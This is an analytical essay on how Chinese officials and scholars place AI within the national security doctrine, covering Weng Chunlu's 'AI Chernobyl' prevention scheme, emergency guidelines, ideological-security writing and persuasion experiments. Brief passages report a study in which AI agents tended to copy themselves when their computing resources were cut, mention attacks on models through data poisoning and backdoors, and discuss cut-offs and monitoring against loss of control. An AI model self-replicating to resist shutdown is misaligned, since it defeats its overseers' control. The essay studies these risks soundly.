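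This calculation assumes that the links are independent. If the phone company uses the same forecasting system to decide how far to charge its batteries, the bad forecast both causes the power cut and leaves the masts with too little backup power. The chance of a protest is then higher than one in 16. A network map could show this shared dependence, which a list of risk types would probably miss.

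The example also shows a problem with the theory. A human forecaster could have made the first mistake, and most of the chain would have followed in the same way. AI differs because many organisations may rely on one system, so a single fault appears in all of them at once. If they use different systems, AI is much more like any other technology that sometimes fails.

The network is also hard to map. Financial regulators, who use the term systemic risk too, can ask banks how much they owe one another. To map AI use, officials would need to know which organisations use which models and for what, and much of this changes whenever a company updates its software.

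An official who ranked risks only by their connections might also neglect people whose misfortunes don't spread. A hospital system that gives one patient the wrong dose may disturb no other node, so the error would rank near the bottom, although the doctrine's purpose is people's security.

### Where officials have put AI

The clearest high-level statement on the question came from Xi on 28 February 2025, at the Politburo study session on building a safer China. After discussing political security, he called for a better system of *public* security and listed AI under it, after disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and network security. The wording appears in study material for Party committees at Lanzhou University (April 2025).

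"Public security" can mislead English readers because it is also the usual name for China's police. The Chinese term Xi used, *gonggong anquan*, covers accidents, epidemics and unsafe products, so "public safety" would often be a better translation.

AI therefore fell under public security, with medicines and mines, rather than under the new fields, with space and the polar regions, which suggests different remedies. For the new fields, the ministry had recommended specialists and international rules. For public security, Xi wanted the authorities to shift towards preventing harm. With medicines, that usually means testing before sale, inspecting factories and recalling bad batches.

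The revised National Emergency Response Plan from the same week fits this approach. It replaced a 2005 plan and covers how China prevents, responds to and recovers from major disasters. The plan includes AI among the risks to monitor, and Concordia AI reads this as a sign that AI is becoming part of emergency planning. Besides monitoring, an emergency team would also need to know who may switch off a failing system and what would replace it.

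Other official and semi-official texts still put AI elsewhere. The government's May 2025 white paper has a separate heading for the security of emerging fields, which include AI. According to China Policy's summary of his 2026 article, Chen Xiangyang of CICIR similarly counts AI among ten emerging domains and discusses public safety separately, under disaster monitoring, workplace safety and critical infrastructure.

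The Lanzhou booklet contains two answers to whether AI is a security domain of its own. Besides Xi's remarks, it has questions and answers on politics, culture, society, technology, networks and ecology. AI has no entry of its own there, and the compilers mention it under science and technology security, where they call for faster legislation on AI, gene editing and medical diagnosis. The questions and answers look old, since they refer to no major Party meeting after the October 2019 plenum, so they are better evidence of how slowly teaching material changes than of official thinking in 2025.

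| Date | Text | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Xi's speech introducing the doctrine | not among the 11 fields |
| 2020 | Ministry of Education guidelines | not among the listed fields; in the appendix, an arena of military struggle |
| April 2022 | Chen Wenqing's article | one of 20 fields |
| February 2025 | Xi at the Politburo study session | part of public security |
| April 2025 | Lanzhou questions and answers | part of science and technology security |
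| May 2025 | White paper | an emerging field |
| 2026 | Chen Xiangyang's article | one of ten emerging domains |

Officials have kept AI on the list of security domains while also treating it as part of other domains. These approaches are mostly compatible, because the list mainly determines who should pay attention, while a theory of how domains connect explains how harm spreads. The ambiguity about AI's status becomes a problem when someone has to spend money, take responsibility or write a law.

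### What depends on the choice

An agency that wants a budget for AI security can argue for it more easily if AI is a named field, because it can point to the official list. If AI is a factor in every field, the money has to come from the budgets for health, energy, transport and so on, where AI security competes with needs that officials there know better. Research funding already works somewhat like this. Tang and his co-authors found security topics under 14 subject groups, from philosophy to management, in the guides for China's main social science fund. A scholar who studies AI and security could therefore apply under several of them, but might have to present the work as law to one panel and as journalism to another.

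Assigning responsibility raises a similar problem. Article 39 of the National Security Law requires each central ministry to manage security in its own field. A separate AI domain would need a lead ministry, which might understand models well but know little about hospitals or power grids. If every ministry shares the task, each will know its own sector but may assume that someone else has tested the model. Chen Wenqing insists that national security is never the job of a single department. That is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't settle who should respond when a system used by six ministries fails.

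Treating AI as its own security domain favours a general AI statute with its own regulator, while treating it as a cross-cutting issue favours changing the existing rules for sectors such as medicines, vehicles and banking. The National Security Law takes the first approach to older fields, with separate articles on politics, culture, networks, ecology and others. Zhang and Zhang's theory would be hard to write into either kind of law, because a legal duty usually falls on a particular person or company, while a systemic risk lies in the connections between them. Legislators could still require companies to report which outside models they depend on.

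Chinese universities commonly count one credit as about 16 class hours, so a one-credit course that divided its time equally among Chen Wenqing's 20 fields would give AI less than one class hour. Teachers could save time by discussing AI in the lectures on war, jobs and networks, but students might then never learn how an AI system works or fails.

Specialists have to choose between several departments. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, report that "intelligent" security and safety became a postgraduate branch of safety science and engineering in January 2024, with no matching undergraduate degree. They write "security & safety" throughout, which avoids choosing one English word for *anquan*.

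They propose three new disciplines. The first would study the safety of AI systems, the second would use AI to improve safety elsewhere, and the third would deal with the new risks that AI creates. These match the three parts of Fang's scheme almost exactly, and only the third is close to what national security scholars usually write about. In the power-cut example, a student trained in the first discipline might find the bad temperature data, while one trained in the third might foresee the protest. The proposal would work best if these students took some classes together, since otherwise neither would learn much about the steps in between.

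## Central Party School writing on AI risk for officials

The Central Party School trains the officials who have to act on the security doctrine. Its writing about AI is more practical from some authors than from others. The School's teachers and doctoral students also write for academic journals, and its newspaper, *Study Times*, prints articles by outsiders as well.

### An AI version of Chernobyl

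Weng Chunlu (2025) gives the most detailed plan in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), published in *China Soft Science*, a journal on science and technology policy. He was a doctoral student in the School's department of politics and law, working on national security policy and law. The article appeared in the journal's section on strategy and decision-making, so he was probably writing more for researchers and policy advisers than for the cadres who study at the School.

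Weng wants to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident, the 1986 explosion at a Soviet nuclear power station. He starts from the sociological idea that modernisation is "reflexive", meaning that it also produces things that can halt it. Nuclear power was one of modernisation's great achievements and led to Chernobyl, so he thinks AI, as another such achievement, could lead to a disaster on the same scale.

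This is only an analogy, since many modern technologies have never caused a disaster like Chernobyl. Weng's argument therefore depends on what he says about AI itself, and he emphasises two of its features.

Weng calls the first "cognitive asymmetry". A diagnostic system that has learned from millions of cases may treat a rare symptom as decisive, and the doctor can't see why. Weng expects people who can no longer do without AI to waver between obeying it blindly and distrusting it.

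A second risk is that AI decisions can be irreversible. A self-driving car may recognise a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, which leaves nobody time to correct a faulty sensor. Small errors can then grow, because a system may reinforce its own mistakes as it learns, and several systems may behave together in ways that none of them would alone.

Weng divides the resulting dangers into two kinds. "Black swans" are crises that nobody foresaw, such as a fatal medical error whose logic nobody can trace. "Grey rhinos" are large dangers that people can see coming but ignore. His example is racial bias in face recognition, whose early signs people explained away out of habit or commercial interest.

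### What ordinary risk management leaves out

In Weng's account, ordinary risk management has two stages, process and result. While a risk is developing, the authorities decide whether to step in. Because they can't wait for certainty, he accepts that they may act once harm looks likely. They then choose measures to suit the harm they expect. In a sudden crisis, they usually start with forceful measures that restore order quickly, and later turn to measures that protect people's rights and repair the damage the first ones did.

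Weng thinks this approach starts too late because it pays little attention to whoever or whatever creates the risk. He argues that rules on biotechnology, data or networks become mere declarations if the responsible organisations face light penalties or none. He also thinks the approach stops too early, because harm that has already happened keeps having effects and no measure can remove all of them.

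This criticism is fair to emergency management, which mostly deals with events already under way, but less fair to risk management as a whole. Aviation regulators license pilots and approve aircraft designs before anyone flies, and nuclear regulators plan for waste that will outlast the power stations. Weng mainly adds the demand that AI regulators do both.

### From actor to process to result and back to process

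Weng adds a stage at each end, which makes four: actor, process, result and a second process. An imaginary hospital can show how they connect:

1. **Actor:** a company sells the hospital a diagnostic system that learned mostly from patients in large cities. Nobody can fully explain its reasoning.
2. **Process:** for several months it misreads the symptoms of patients from the countryside.
3. **Result:** some of them receive the wrong treatment.
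4. **Second process:** the mistaken diagnoses enter the data for the next version, and young doctors who trained alongside the system no longer notice its errors.

Ordinary risk management would focus on the second and third stages. Weng sets a standard for each of the three links. Transparency connects the actor to the process, prevention acts between the process and the result, and "interruption" (*zuduan*, "blocking" in the English abstract) stops the result from starting a new process.

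He uses his word for "actor", *zhuti*, in two senses. When he criticises existing rules, the actors are organisations that ought to bear responsibility. When he turns to AI, he describes the actor by features of the machine, such as its opaque reasoning. Yet he notes that AI has no legal personality, so a court can't hold it responsible. A regulator would inspect the company's management in the first case and test the model in the second. The chain has a single stage for both, and he doesn't say which should come first.

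### Transparency

After an AI accident, it may be impossible to tell whether the data supplier, the engineer or the hospital was at fault, because each may have contributed a small error. Weng adds that even a correct finding of fault comes too late to undo the damage. He proposes three kinds of transparency.

Independent auditors would use standard tools to trace how a system reached its decisions, and the company would not have to publish its source code. He expects this to change how developers work from the start, much as fire regulations make builders include escape routes in their plans.

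AI systems would also show users what they are about to do and why. A car that slows down suddenly would display a message that it had detected a fast-moving object and was preparing to brake, and the passenger could press a button to report a mistake.

Finally, a label on each piece of data would record where it came from, what uses its owner had authorised and where it had gone. A person whose fitness band had supplied heart readings to an insurer could find this out and make the insurer stop.

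In Weng's own account, the car decides in a tenth of a second. No passenger could read the message and respond in that time, so the button might improve the car's next decision but couldn't prevent this accident. The audits depend on tools that can follow every step of a decision, which auditors don't yet have for large language models. Weng also suggests using blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to ensure that deleted data is gone. A blockchain could show that a company had registered a deletion, but not that no copies remained.

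### Prevention: thresholds, worst cases and redundancy

Weng defines a safety threshold as the last point in a system's development at which people can still control its risks. He rejects fixed thresholds because strict ones hold back useful technology and any of them may stop protecting people when conditions change. He proposes a threshold that would "breathe", adjusting to readings from inside the system, changes in its surroundings and lessons from past incidents.

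A delivery robot, for instance, might be allowed 20 kilometres an hour on a dry, empty road but only 5 in rain, or after a similar robot's sensor had failed. The operator would have to justify each change to outside reviewers and show users the current safety level. If a change made the service worse, users would receive compensation.

Setting a threshold for an ability such as deceiving one's operators is much harder than setting one for speed, which is easy to measure. Weng proposes no unit or test for such abilities. Commercial pressure could also gradually push a movable threshold upwards, and his scheme's main protection against this is the duty to explain each change.

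For the worst case, he wants planners to treat catastrophe as a certainty rather than as an event of low probability. His measures include:

- continuous monitoring of a system's internal reasoning as well as its output
- an ethics check that the system can't bypass
- a physical cut-off, separate from the software, that works like a circuit breaker
- monthly audits for models that can write code on their own
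- a deposit for robots, in proportion to the greatest damage they could do
- lifelong liability for developers
- a worldwide mechanism under which an alarm in one region could freeze the same functions in similar systems everywhere until experts had assessed them

The cut-off is the most practical of these because it works even if nobody understands the system, but it only stops a system running on the machines it controls. A copy on another company's servers would keep running after the first company cut the power. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes a 2025 study in which Shanghai AI Lab placed AI agents in situations where they might copy themselves, such as when someone was reducing their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

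Nearly every leading model can now write code on its own, so the rule on code-writing models no longer helps a regulator decide where to look first. The worldwide freeze would be politically difficult because each government would have to let another country's alarm shut down its systems. A false or malicious alarm could disable hospitals, and Weng doesn't say who would verify it.

Treating catastrophe as certain also makes budgeting difficult, because almost any precaution is then worth its price and an official has no basis for refusing one. Weng insists that he doesn't want to restrict technical progress, so perhaps the advice is best taken more narrowly, to mean that officials should write the emergency plan as if it will be used but decide how much to spend on it using probabilities.

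His third preventive measure is redundancy, meaning several different kinds of protection rather than copies of the same one. A city that uses advanced AI to manage its services would keep a basic offline version to maintain water and electricity. A medical chatbot would have to pass a case to a doctor after a set number of answers. For each weak point, developers would submit at least three solutions based on different technology, and a third party would test them and choose the best combination. Wu Jiangxing's mimic defence relies on the same principle.

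If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If they all depend on the same sensor and fail only when it does, they fail together one time in ten, so the second and third add no protection.

This is also the part of the article that an official could use soonest. For example, a mayor can ask whether the waterworks could run for a week without its AI system, even if there is no national AI law.

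### Interruption

The last standard comes from Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who argued that technology must not endanger the conditions in which later generations will live. Weng applies it to energy use, "ethical debt" and the place of human work in society.

He proposes scoring AI systems on the electricity they use during training, publishing a ranking of companies' products, and charging the heaviest consumers a rising tax. Developers would remain responsible for energy costs that only become visible a generation later.

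Ethical debt is the harm that one generation of AI leaves for the next, such as biased data, or biometric records that a future system might decipher and misuse. Before launching a new system, a company would compensate users harmed by the previous one. A company with a bad record would face stricter reviews and find it harder to obtain computing power.

To preserve human work, Weng proposes reserving some tasks for people and certifying how much of the work they do, for example in kindergartens and restaurants. A firm that replaced workers with robots would pay to retrain the workers. A system's backers would have to simulate its effect on jobs before introducing it. Huang and Yao proposed much less for the unemployed in 2023.

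Some of these rules could backfire. A company that owes compensation only when it launches a replacement has a reason to keep the faulty system running. Liability across generations is also weak if the developer has closed by then, so a fund that companies pay into from the start would be more reliable.

These measures address risks that fit Weng's category of grey rhinos and have little to do with Chernobyl. Electricity consumption and job losses can grow even when every system works as its owner intended, and a circuit breaker wouldn't help with either. Including these measures broadens the article from extreme accidents to most of what AI might do to society.

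### What kind of accident Weng means

Weng calls the "Chernobyl accident" a metaphor and doesn't define it strictly, but he seems to mean an accident in which people lose control of AI. In his worst case, AI breaks out of human control, and society's values, science and technology, and social order all collapse. His definition of the safety threshold also depends on whether people are still in control.

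He describes the danger as coming from technical failure, and most of his examples are errors, such as a car that misreads a road sign or a military drone that attacks the wrong target. He says little about deliberate misuse. He mentions another scholar's warning that foreign AI could spread hostile ideology, but he offers no plan for dealing with terrorists or criminals who use a working system.

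Weng doesn't fully explain how an error could lead to AI escaping human control. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster than people can control it. But Weng's own mechanism, in which small mistakes grow through a chain of automatic decisions, explains a market crash much better than it explains a machine that resists its operators.

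Still, he takes the possibility seriously enough to suggest that some people in essential sectors should live entirely apart from AI, so that it could never learn how they think. He borrows the idea from the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, who keep their plans for defending humanity in their heads. He admits this may sound like science fiction.

Weng doesn't examine how the reactor's flawed design and its operators' decision to switch off safety systems for a test helped cause the real Chernobyl accident. The Soviet government then waited more than two days before announcing it. Weng's transparency rules would open algorithms and companies to inspection, but none of them would require officials to report bad news.

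### The emergency guidelines of September 2025

At a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, according to a collection of his remarks on the Party website Dangjian. Weng had submitted his article 16 days earlier, so he wasn't simply elaborating on the speech, though he revised the article afterwards.

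The standards committee TC260 followed in September with guidelines for AI emergencies, which Concordia AI summarises in AI Safety in China. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches or tampering, and cyber-attacks. They set four levels of severity based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. The highest level includes mass disinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, suspend a service if necessary and report serious incidents to regulators.

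The guidelines include monitoring and drills that Weng would recognise, but nothing on loss of control, which is his worst case. They are addressed to companies that provide AI services, so a city official whose traffic system failed would learn from them what the supplier should do, but not how to run the city in the meantime.

### What *Study Times* prints by outsiders

In 2025 *Study Times* published an essay on AI and cyber-attacks by Han Honggui, dean of the School of Computer Science at Beijing University of Technology. AI Safety in China summarises the essay.

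Han argues that existing defences are too slow and depend too much on manual work and fixed rules. Many security programs compare a file with a library of "signatures", fragments of code from known malware. AI can rewrite malware so that each copy does the same damage but matches no signature in the library. Attacks also move across networks while organisations defend themselves separately, so one compromised computer can start a chain reaction. Attackers can also target AI models themselves, using poisoned data, misleading inputs and hidden "backdoors".

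He recommends defences that predict attacks and adapt to them, which organisations could rent from a specialist provider ("security as a service"). He also says developers should train models to withstand attacks, protect their data, add watermarks and be more open about how the models work.

For an official without technical training, this is mainly advice about what to buy. It makes good sense for a county government that can't hire its own security engineers, but if hundreds of counties rent from one provider, they all share its flaws. An attacker could also send slightly odd traffic to a defence that keeps learning, for months, until it accepted the real attack as normal. This is a form of the data poisoning Han warns about.

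Concordia AI finds the essay technically sophisticated but points out that Han concentrates on using AI for defence and says much less about curbing its misuse. An official who followed his advice would protect government networks better but would have no new way to restrain a company whose model the attackers had used.

Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, raised a different concern in the newspaper, that algorithms will spread the wrong values. Grey (2025), in *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems*, quotes the article, which Zhao published shortly after a Politburo study session on online disorder. Zhao wants political supervision of what algorithms promote, and he asks the authorities to strengthen "value guidance over algorithms" and to keep technology from departing from the "correct orientation".

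Grey also predicts that credit scores and job searches will reward ideological conformity, but the quoted passage concerns only the values and tastes that technology spreads among the public. Those are a propaganda official's usual responsibility.

Han would have an official consult the network engineers, while Zhao would have them consult the propaganda office. Neither is on the School's staff, so their articles are better evidence of what the newspaper's editors thought officials should read than of the School's position.

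The school's academic journals also publish outsiders. The National Academy of Governance, the same institution under another name, publishes *行政管理改革* ("Administrative Reform"), which in August 2024 carried *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* ("Frontier Trends, Governance Challenges and Responses in AI Development") by Xue Lan and Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University. They sort AI's dangers into endogenous, application and socio-economic risks. TC260's first framework, issued a month later, had only two groups. Xue and Wang say regulation is difficult partly because companies know more than their regulators and because the costs and benefits of precautions don't match. They recommend more spending on safety, better regulation, self-regulation by companies and international cooperation.

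### What Party School staff write

Wang Yukai of the Central Party School has served on the state's expert advisory committee on informatisation, the spread of digital technology through government and the economy. Wang's *全球AI治理面临的共同议题及应对策略* ("Common Issues in Global AI Governance and Strategies for Responding to Them", 2026) presents AI governance as a concern that all countries share. It appeared in the journal of the Tianjin Party School, whose readers are largely other Party School scholars.

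Teachers at provincial Party schools also write about AI risk. In 2025, two at the Henan school wrote *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径* ("Risks in Spreading Mainstream Ideology in the AI Era and Ways to Defuse Them"). They worry that AI will leave the Party's message unheard, distorted or distrusted. Their remedy begins with stronger Party leadership and includes control of the technology and better laws. Zhao, a working propaganda official rather than a teacher, has a similar concern.

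In the May 2025 digest, Lau summarises advice from You Zhibin of the Central Party School on security education, though not specifically on AI. You Zhibin wants this education to extend beyond classrooms, with a clear account of how each level of government should provide it. It should reach cadres, other public officials, students, technical experts, company staff and the general public, so that all of them help to defend the state.

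| Author and position | Likely readers | Risks named | Action for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng, doctoral student, Central Party School | researchers and policy advisers | technical failures that end in loss of control; burdens on later generations | require audits, cut-offs and backup systems |
| Han, university dean (outsider) | Party officials | AI-driven cyber-attacks; attacks on models | adopt defences that adapt |
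| Zhao, deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department (outsider) | Party officials | algorithms that spread the wrong values | supervise what algorithms promote |
| Xue and Wang Jingyu, Tsinghua scholars (outsiders) | scholars and administrators | endogenous, application and socio-economic risks | spend more on safety and improve regulation |
| Wang Yukai, Central Party School; former state adviser | Party School scholars | governance problems common to all countries | strategies for global governance |
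| Two authors, Henan Party School | scholars of ideology | official ideology unheard, distorted or distrusted | strengthen Party leadership, technical control and laws |
| You, Central Party School (rank not stated) | organisers of security education | none specific to AI | organise training at every level of government |

You's advice matters for AI because Weng's safeguards depend on people who can use them. A cut-off does little good if the night shift at the waterworks doesn't know when to use it or fears punishment for a false alarm. Training could teach staff when to use it, but their fear of punishment depends on how superiors judge them.

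Some provinces already judge officials partly on security. Lau reports that Jiangxi includes it in cadres' performance evaluations, under a system that extends from the province down to its counties. This gives officials a reason to take security seriously, but it could also encourage them to conceal an AI failure if a reported incident counts against them, repeating the Soviet government's mistake after Chernobyl.

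## AI as a threat to ideology and public opinion

Zhao Weidong, the propaganda official who wanted "value guidance over algorithms", contributed to a large Chinese literature on ideological security, which means protecting the Party's official values and public support for them. Many contributors work in university departments of Marxism, philosophy or public administration. They count a change in what people believe as damage to the state, even if no computer fails and nobody loses money.

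### Three threats to political security

In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* (roughly, "How AI Affects Political Security, and Governing the Risks"), Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan (2022) of the China University of Mining and Technology describe the political side of this danger as threats to ideology, political institutions and sovereignty over the network. The article deals with recommendation algorithms, forged videos and automated social media accounts rather than chatbots. Zhang's faculty page dates it to 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release.

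Network sovereignty is a state's right to run its part of the internet without outside intrusion. Zhang and Xu think technically advanced countries are tempted to use their lead to watch and pressure others, and they cite PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. They also fear that forged videos will mislead leaders during a crisis and push two states into a conflict neither had planned.

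The threat to ideology is that people drift away from official values. Recommendation systems may keep them in information cocoons, and foreign groups may target receptive online communities with "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that reject its own. Zhang and Xu add that a constant stream of fragmented information leaves people with a shallow grasp of official ideology. This could happen even to people who have no objection to the Party and see no hostile messages.

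Political institutions are at risk partly because laws and bureaucracies were designed for human conduct and fit algorithms poorly. A forged video could also turn a local incident into mass protest or even help bring down a government. Over time, people who can no longer trust what they see may become suspicious of everything and indifferent to politics.

### Why the gatekeepers fail

Some of the causes Zhang and Xu give are technical. Rich countries are ahead in AI, and training data may be false or biased. A model may also "overfit", matching its training data too closely and doing badly on new cases. If officials rely on such a model, their policy may fail, which may lead to rumours, so the state's own AI can endanger political security.

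Zhang and Xu's most distinctive explanation comes from gatekeeping theory in communication research, which holds that information enters a channel only if it fits the group's norms or the gatekeepers' values. In older media, the gatekeepers were mostly professional editors. Now people share the job with software, and Zhang and Xu think both fail at it.

On the human side, engineers and companies build their prejudices and commercial interests into the software, and the public can't see inside it to object. On the technical side, the software recommends more of whatever holds a user's attention, such as violent or titillating clips. Serious political commentary disappears from view because few people choose it, so official ideology can lose its audience without anyone deciding to suppress it.

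These scholars want people to take back some of the gatekeeping now done by algorithms. Many of the new gatekeepers would be ordinary users, whom the government would teach to recognise manipulation and who could adjust their own recommendations. Platforms would face audits of their algorithms, official reprimands and heavier penalties.

Zhang and Xu also blame the relationship between platforms, users and the state. People give up some privacy, equality and freedom for convenience, and systems that label certain users as less valuable reduce those users' chances of taking part in politics. Platforms steer attention towards entertainment, partly for profit and partly to avoid the risks of sensitive political subjects. Zhang and Xu consider the resulting apathy a security problem, but they don't discuss why political subjects are risky for a Chinese platform, which is surely due in part to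 the state's own penalties.

Zhang and Hu Zhengrong (2024) give business a larger role in *资本、技术与权力的互构* ("The Mutual Construction of Capital, Technology and Power"). They argue that AI affects political security through capital, technology and power, and may marginalize state sovereignty, make the government's hold on power more fragile and make political institutions less just. They recommend using AI to withstand foreign pressure, restraining capital through better rules, and sharing the responsibility, burdens and benefits of AI more fairly. The last proposal addresses a risk that controlling information would not remove, because people who lose out from AI could still turn against the political system.

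### Five ways to lose an audience

Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei, the two teachers at the Henan Party School, focus on how AI affects the official message. They write that official ideology may lose its voice, accuracy, standing, credibility or effect. Their Chinese terms for these five failures all begin with the character *shi*, "to lose".

A hypothetical campaign to explain a later retirement age could fail in several distinct ways. Recommendation systems might never show it to anyone under 30, or a chatbot might give the wrong age. People might see the correct version and ignore it as old-fashioned, or read it and not believe it. They might also believe it and still refuse to cooperate. Better distribution would help the campaign reach people under 30 but could make disbelief worse, because people would more often hear a message they distrust.

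Wang and Yuan's remedies include "supply-side reform", a phrase from economic policy that here seems to mean improving what the Party itself produces. They also describe the risks as hard to notice, control, identify and predict. That makes the theory hard to test, because a lack of visible harm could mean that there is no danger or that nobody has noticed it.

### What "cognitive" means to engineers

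Huang, Zheng and Shang (2023) approach beliefs from an engineering perspective in *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety*. The paper comes from a digital switching research centre in Zhengzhou and Fudan University, and builds on Wu Jiangxing's mimic defence.

They divide a person's "cognitive domain" into what the person believes, doubts and doesn't know about. Their example is the colour of an object. A person who has never heard of the object doesn't know its colour. When someone says it is red, the person has doubts. The person believes it after seeing that the object looks red, but doubts it again when somebody mentions that a red lamp may have been shining on the object.

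A cognitive attack moves an opponent's propositions between these three areas. Each side also manages how propositions are distributed among its own people. The aim is "one-way transparency", in which one side understands the other's intentions and hides its own.

In this model, a belief can be about anything, including the colour of an object. Zhang and Xu are concerned mainly with cognition about the political system, and the harm they see is that people identify with that system less. The engineers also list a broader set of dangers, including loss of privacy, discrimination and a decline in critical thinking, all of which could harm someone whose political opinions never change.

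The model also does not represent whether a belief is true. The warning about the red lamp turns a belief into a doubt, as a lie might, but it leaves the person better informed. A defender who only counted the beliefs that had become doubts would treat the warning as an attack.

Later writing combines the two meanings. In *Algorithm Embedded in Political Security Governance*, Chen Dongdong cites both of Zhang's articles and argues that the content of political security is deepening from regime security to cognitive security. On this view, citizens' doubts about their government can become a security matter before anyone acts on them.

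### How AI is supposed to change minds

*ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理* ("The Mechanism, Logic and Governance of Ideological Risks from ChatGPT and Other Generative AI") states the common view that ideological risk originates in data, worsens in algorithms and spills over from models. Yang Xiaotong (2025), a researcher in philosophy at Zhejiang University, describes the process more fully in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* (roughly, "The Ideological Metaphors of Generative AI and Responses to Their Concrete Risks").

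The argument about training data has four steps:

1. Developers train models on text from the internet, where, according to figures Yang takes from an Alibaba research institute, 59.8 per cent is in English and 1.3 per cent in Chinese.
2. The model learns which words and claims usually go together, and with them the assumptions of the people who wrote the text.
3. It repeats those assumptions in a neutral tone when someone asks about, say, democracy or colonial history.
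4. People who consult it often come to regard the assumptions as common sense, while Marxism becomes less visible.

The figures in the first step describe languages, but the argument depends on a claim about values. Plenty of English text criticises Western governments, and developers adjust models after the initial training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also shows that a model's leaning on a particular subject can differ from its average leaning, so a model that is liberal overall could be conservative on climate change. The proportion of English in the data therefore can't show how a model will answer questions about China.

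Yang accepts that DeepSeek uses the same kind of technology as ChatGPT and carries similar risks. Liu Weibing (2025) of Fudan University wrote *人工智能会生成意识形态吗？* ("Will AI Generate Ideology?") as local governments were connecting DeepSeek to their systems. Liu argues that AI output becomes ideology through use, under the influence of capital and existing ideologies. If Yang and Liu are right, replacing American models with Chinese ones wouldn't remove the danger.

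Recommendation algorithms can change what people see without generating any content. The system records what a user clicks on, builds a profile, supplies similar content and leaves out the rest. Groups of like-minded users then become more extreme, and official ideology has difficulty reaching them. Yang borrows a distinction between an "information bubble", whose members don't realise that other views are missing, and an "echo chamber", whose members distrust outsiders. Yang proposes that platforms reserve a fixed share of recommendations for public issues. This could help people in a bubble, but people in an echo chamber would see the official content and reject it.

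Kong Dechen and Hou Yong are more hopeful. In *生成式人工智能的意识形态治理* ("The Ideological Governance of Generative AI", 2024), they argue that generative AI can also break open information cocoons and spread official ideology more precisely. Whether a chatbot narrows or broadens a person's views could therefore depend on what that person asks.

In the deepfake method Yang describes, one program produces an image and another tries to recognise it as false, and this contest improves the forgeries. Someone then circulates the result with a false account of its origin. Yang worries mainly about forged history. A former colonial power, for example, could weaken a country's memory of its struggle for independence by fabricating film of happy colonial subjects. An article in *数字经济* ("Digital Economy", 2026) adds that false material can enter the training data of later models, which then repeat it.

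An automated persuasion system may profile someone, choose a suitable argument and adapt it to the person's replies. Yang thinks a human-like manner creates "emotional resonance" and makes the values in the system's answers easier to accept. Huang and his fellow engineers propose using similar methods on the public as a defence. Their "mimicry agents" would pass for human users, join debates and produce content "aligned with mainstream values". Some would lead discussions while others followed or acted as "roadblocks".

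### Evidence about messages and evidence about minds

Zhang and Xu's evidence that AI changes beliefs is thin. They report that Reuters found 30 deepfake videos during the 2019 tension between India and Pakistan, and that these inflamed nationalists and escalated the situation. But they say most of the videos showed protests from 2017 with false descriptions, which doesn't require AI. They don't report any measurement of what viewers believed before and after seeing the videos.

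Zhang and Xu's other main example is a 2018 survey by the American company Unisys. Nearly 19 per cent of Americans said they didn't want to vote in the midterm elections because they feared that outsiders would damage the voting system, and almost 86 per cent were worried about such interference. Zhang and Xu conclude from this that AI can shape people's political views. The survey shows that many people feared election interference, but it doesn't show that AI had changed their opinions.

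Research on ChatGPT usually examines what it writes. *ChatGPT的涉华话语构建* ("ChatGPT's Construction of Discourse about China") analyses its answers to prompts about "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and finds repeated themes of authoritarianism, human rights abuses and threat. It also finds that the answers often give arguments on both sides before summing up, and treats this as a way of hiding ChatGPT's ideological position. Because the paper takes both hostile and balanced answers as signs of bias, it is hard to imagine an answer that would count against its theory.

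Shang Huping and Liu Hongmei (2025) reach a more qualified conclusion in *西方“技术的价值中立”理想与国家治理使用中的“卫道”悖论* (roughly, "The Western Ideal of Neutral Technology and the 'Guardian' Paradox in Governance"). They find that ChatGPT defends Western systems of government and attacks those of countries unfriendly to the West, but isn't exclusionary in this way when it serves individual users, the people whose beliefs the other scholars worry about.

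### What persuasion experiments have measured

Experiments in Britain and the United States provide the missing evidence on whether opinions change, because they record people's opinions before and after a conversation or compare them with a control group's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first study, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again.

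Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans.

AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports the fear of automated persuasion, but the cause is different from the emotional resonance Yang describes.

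Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who already did. A government worried about unrest might therefore have more to fear from AI that mobilises people with existing grievances than from AI that converts loyal citizens.

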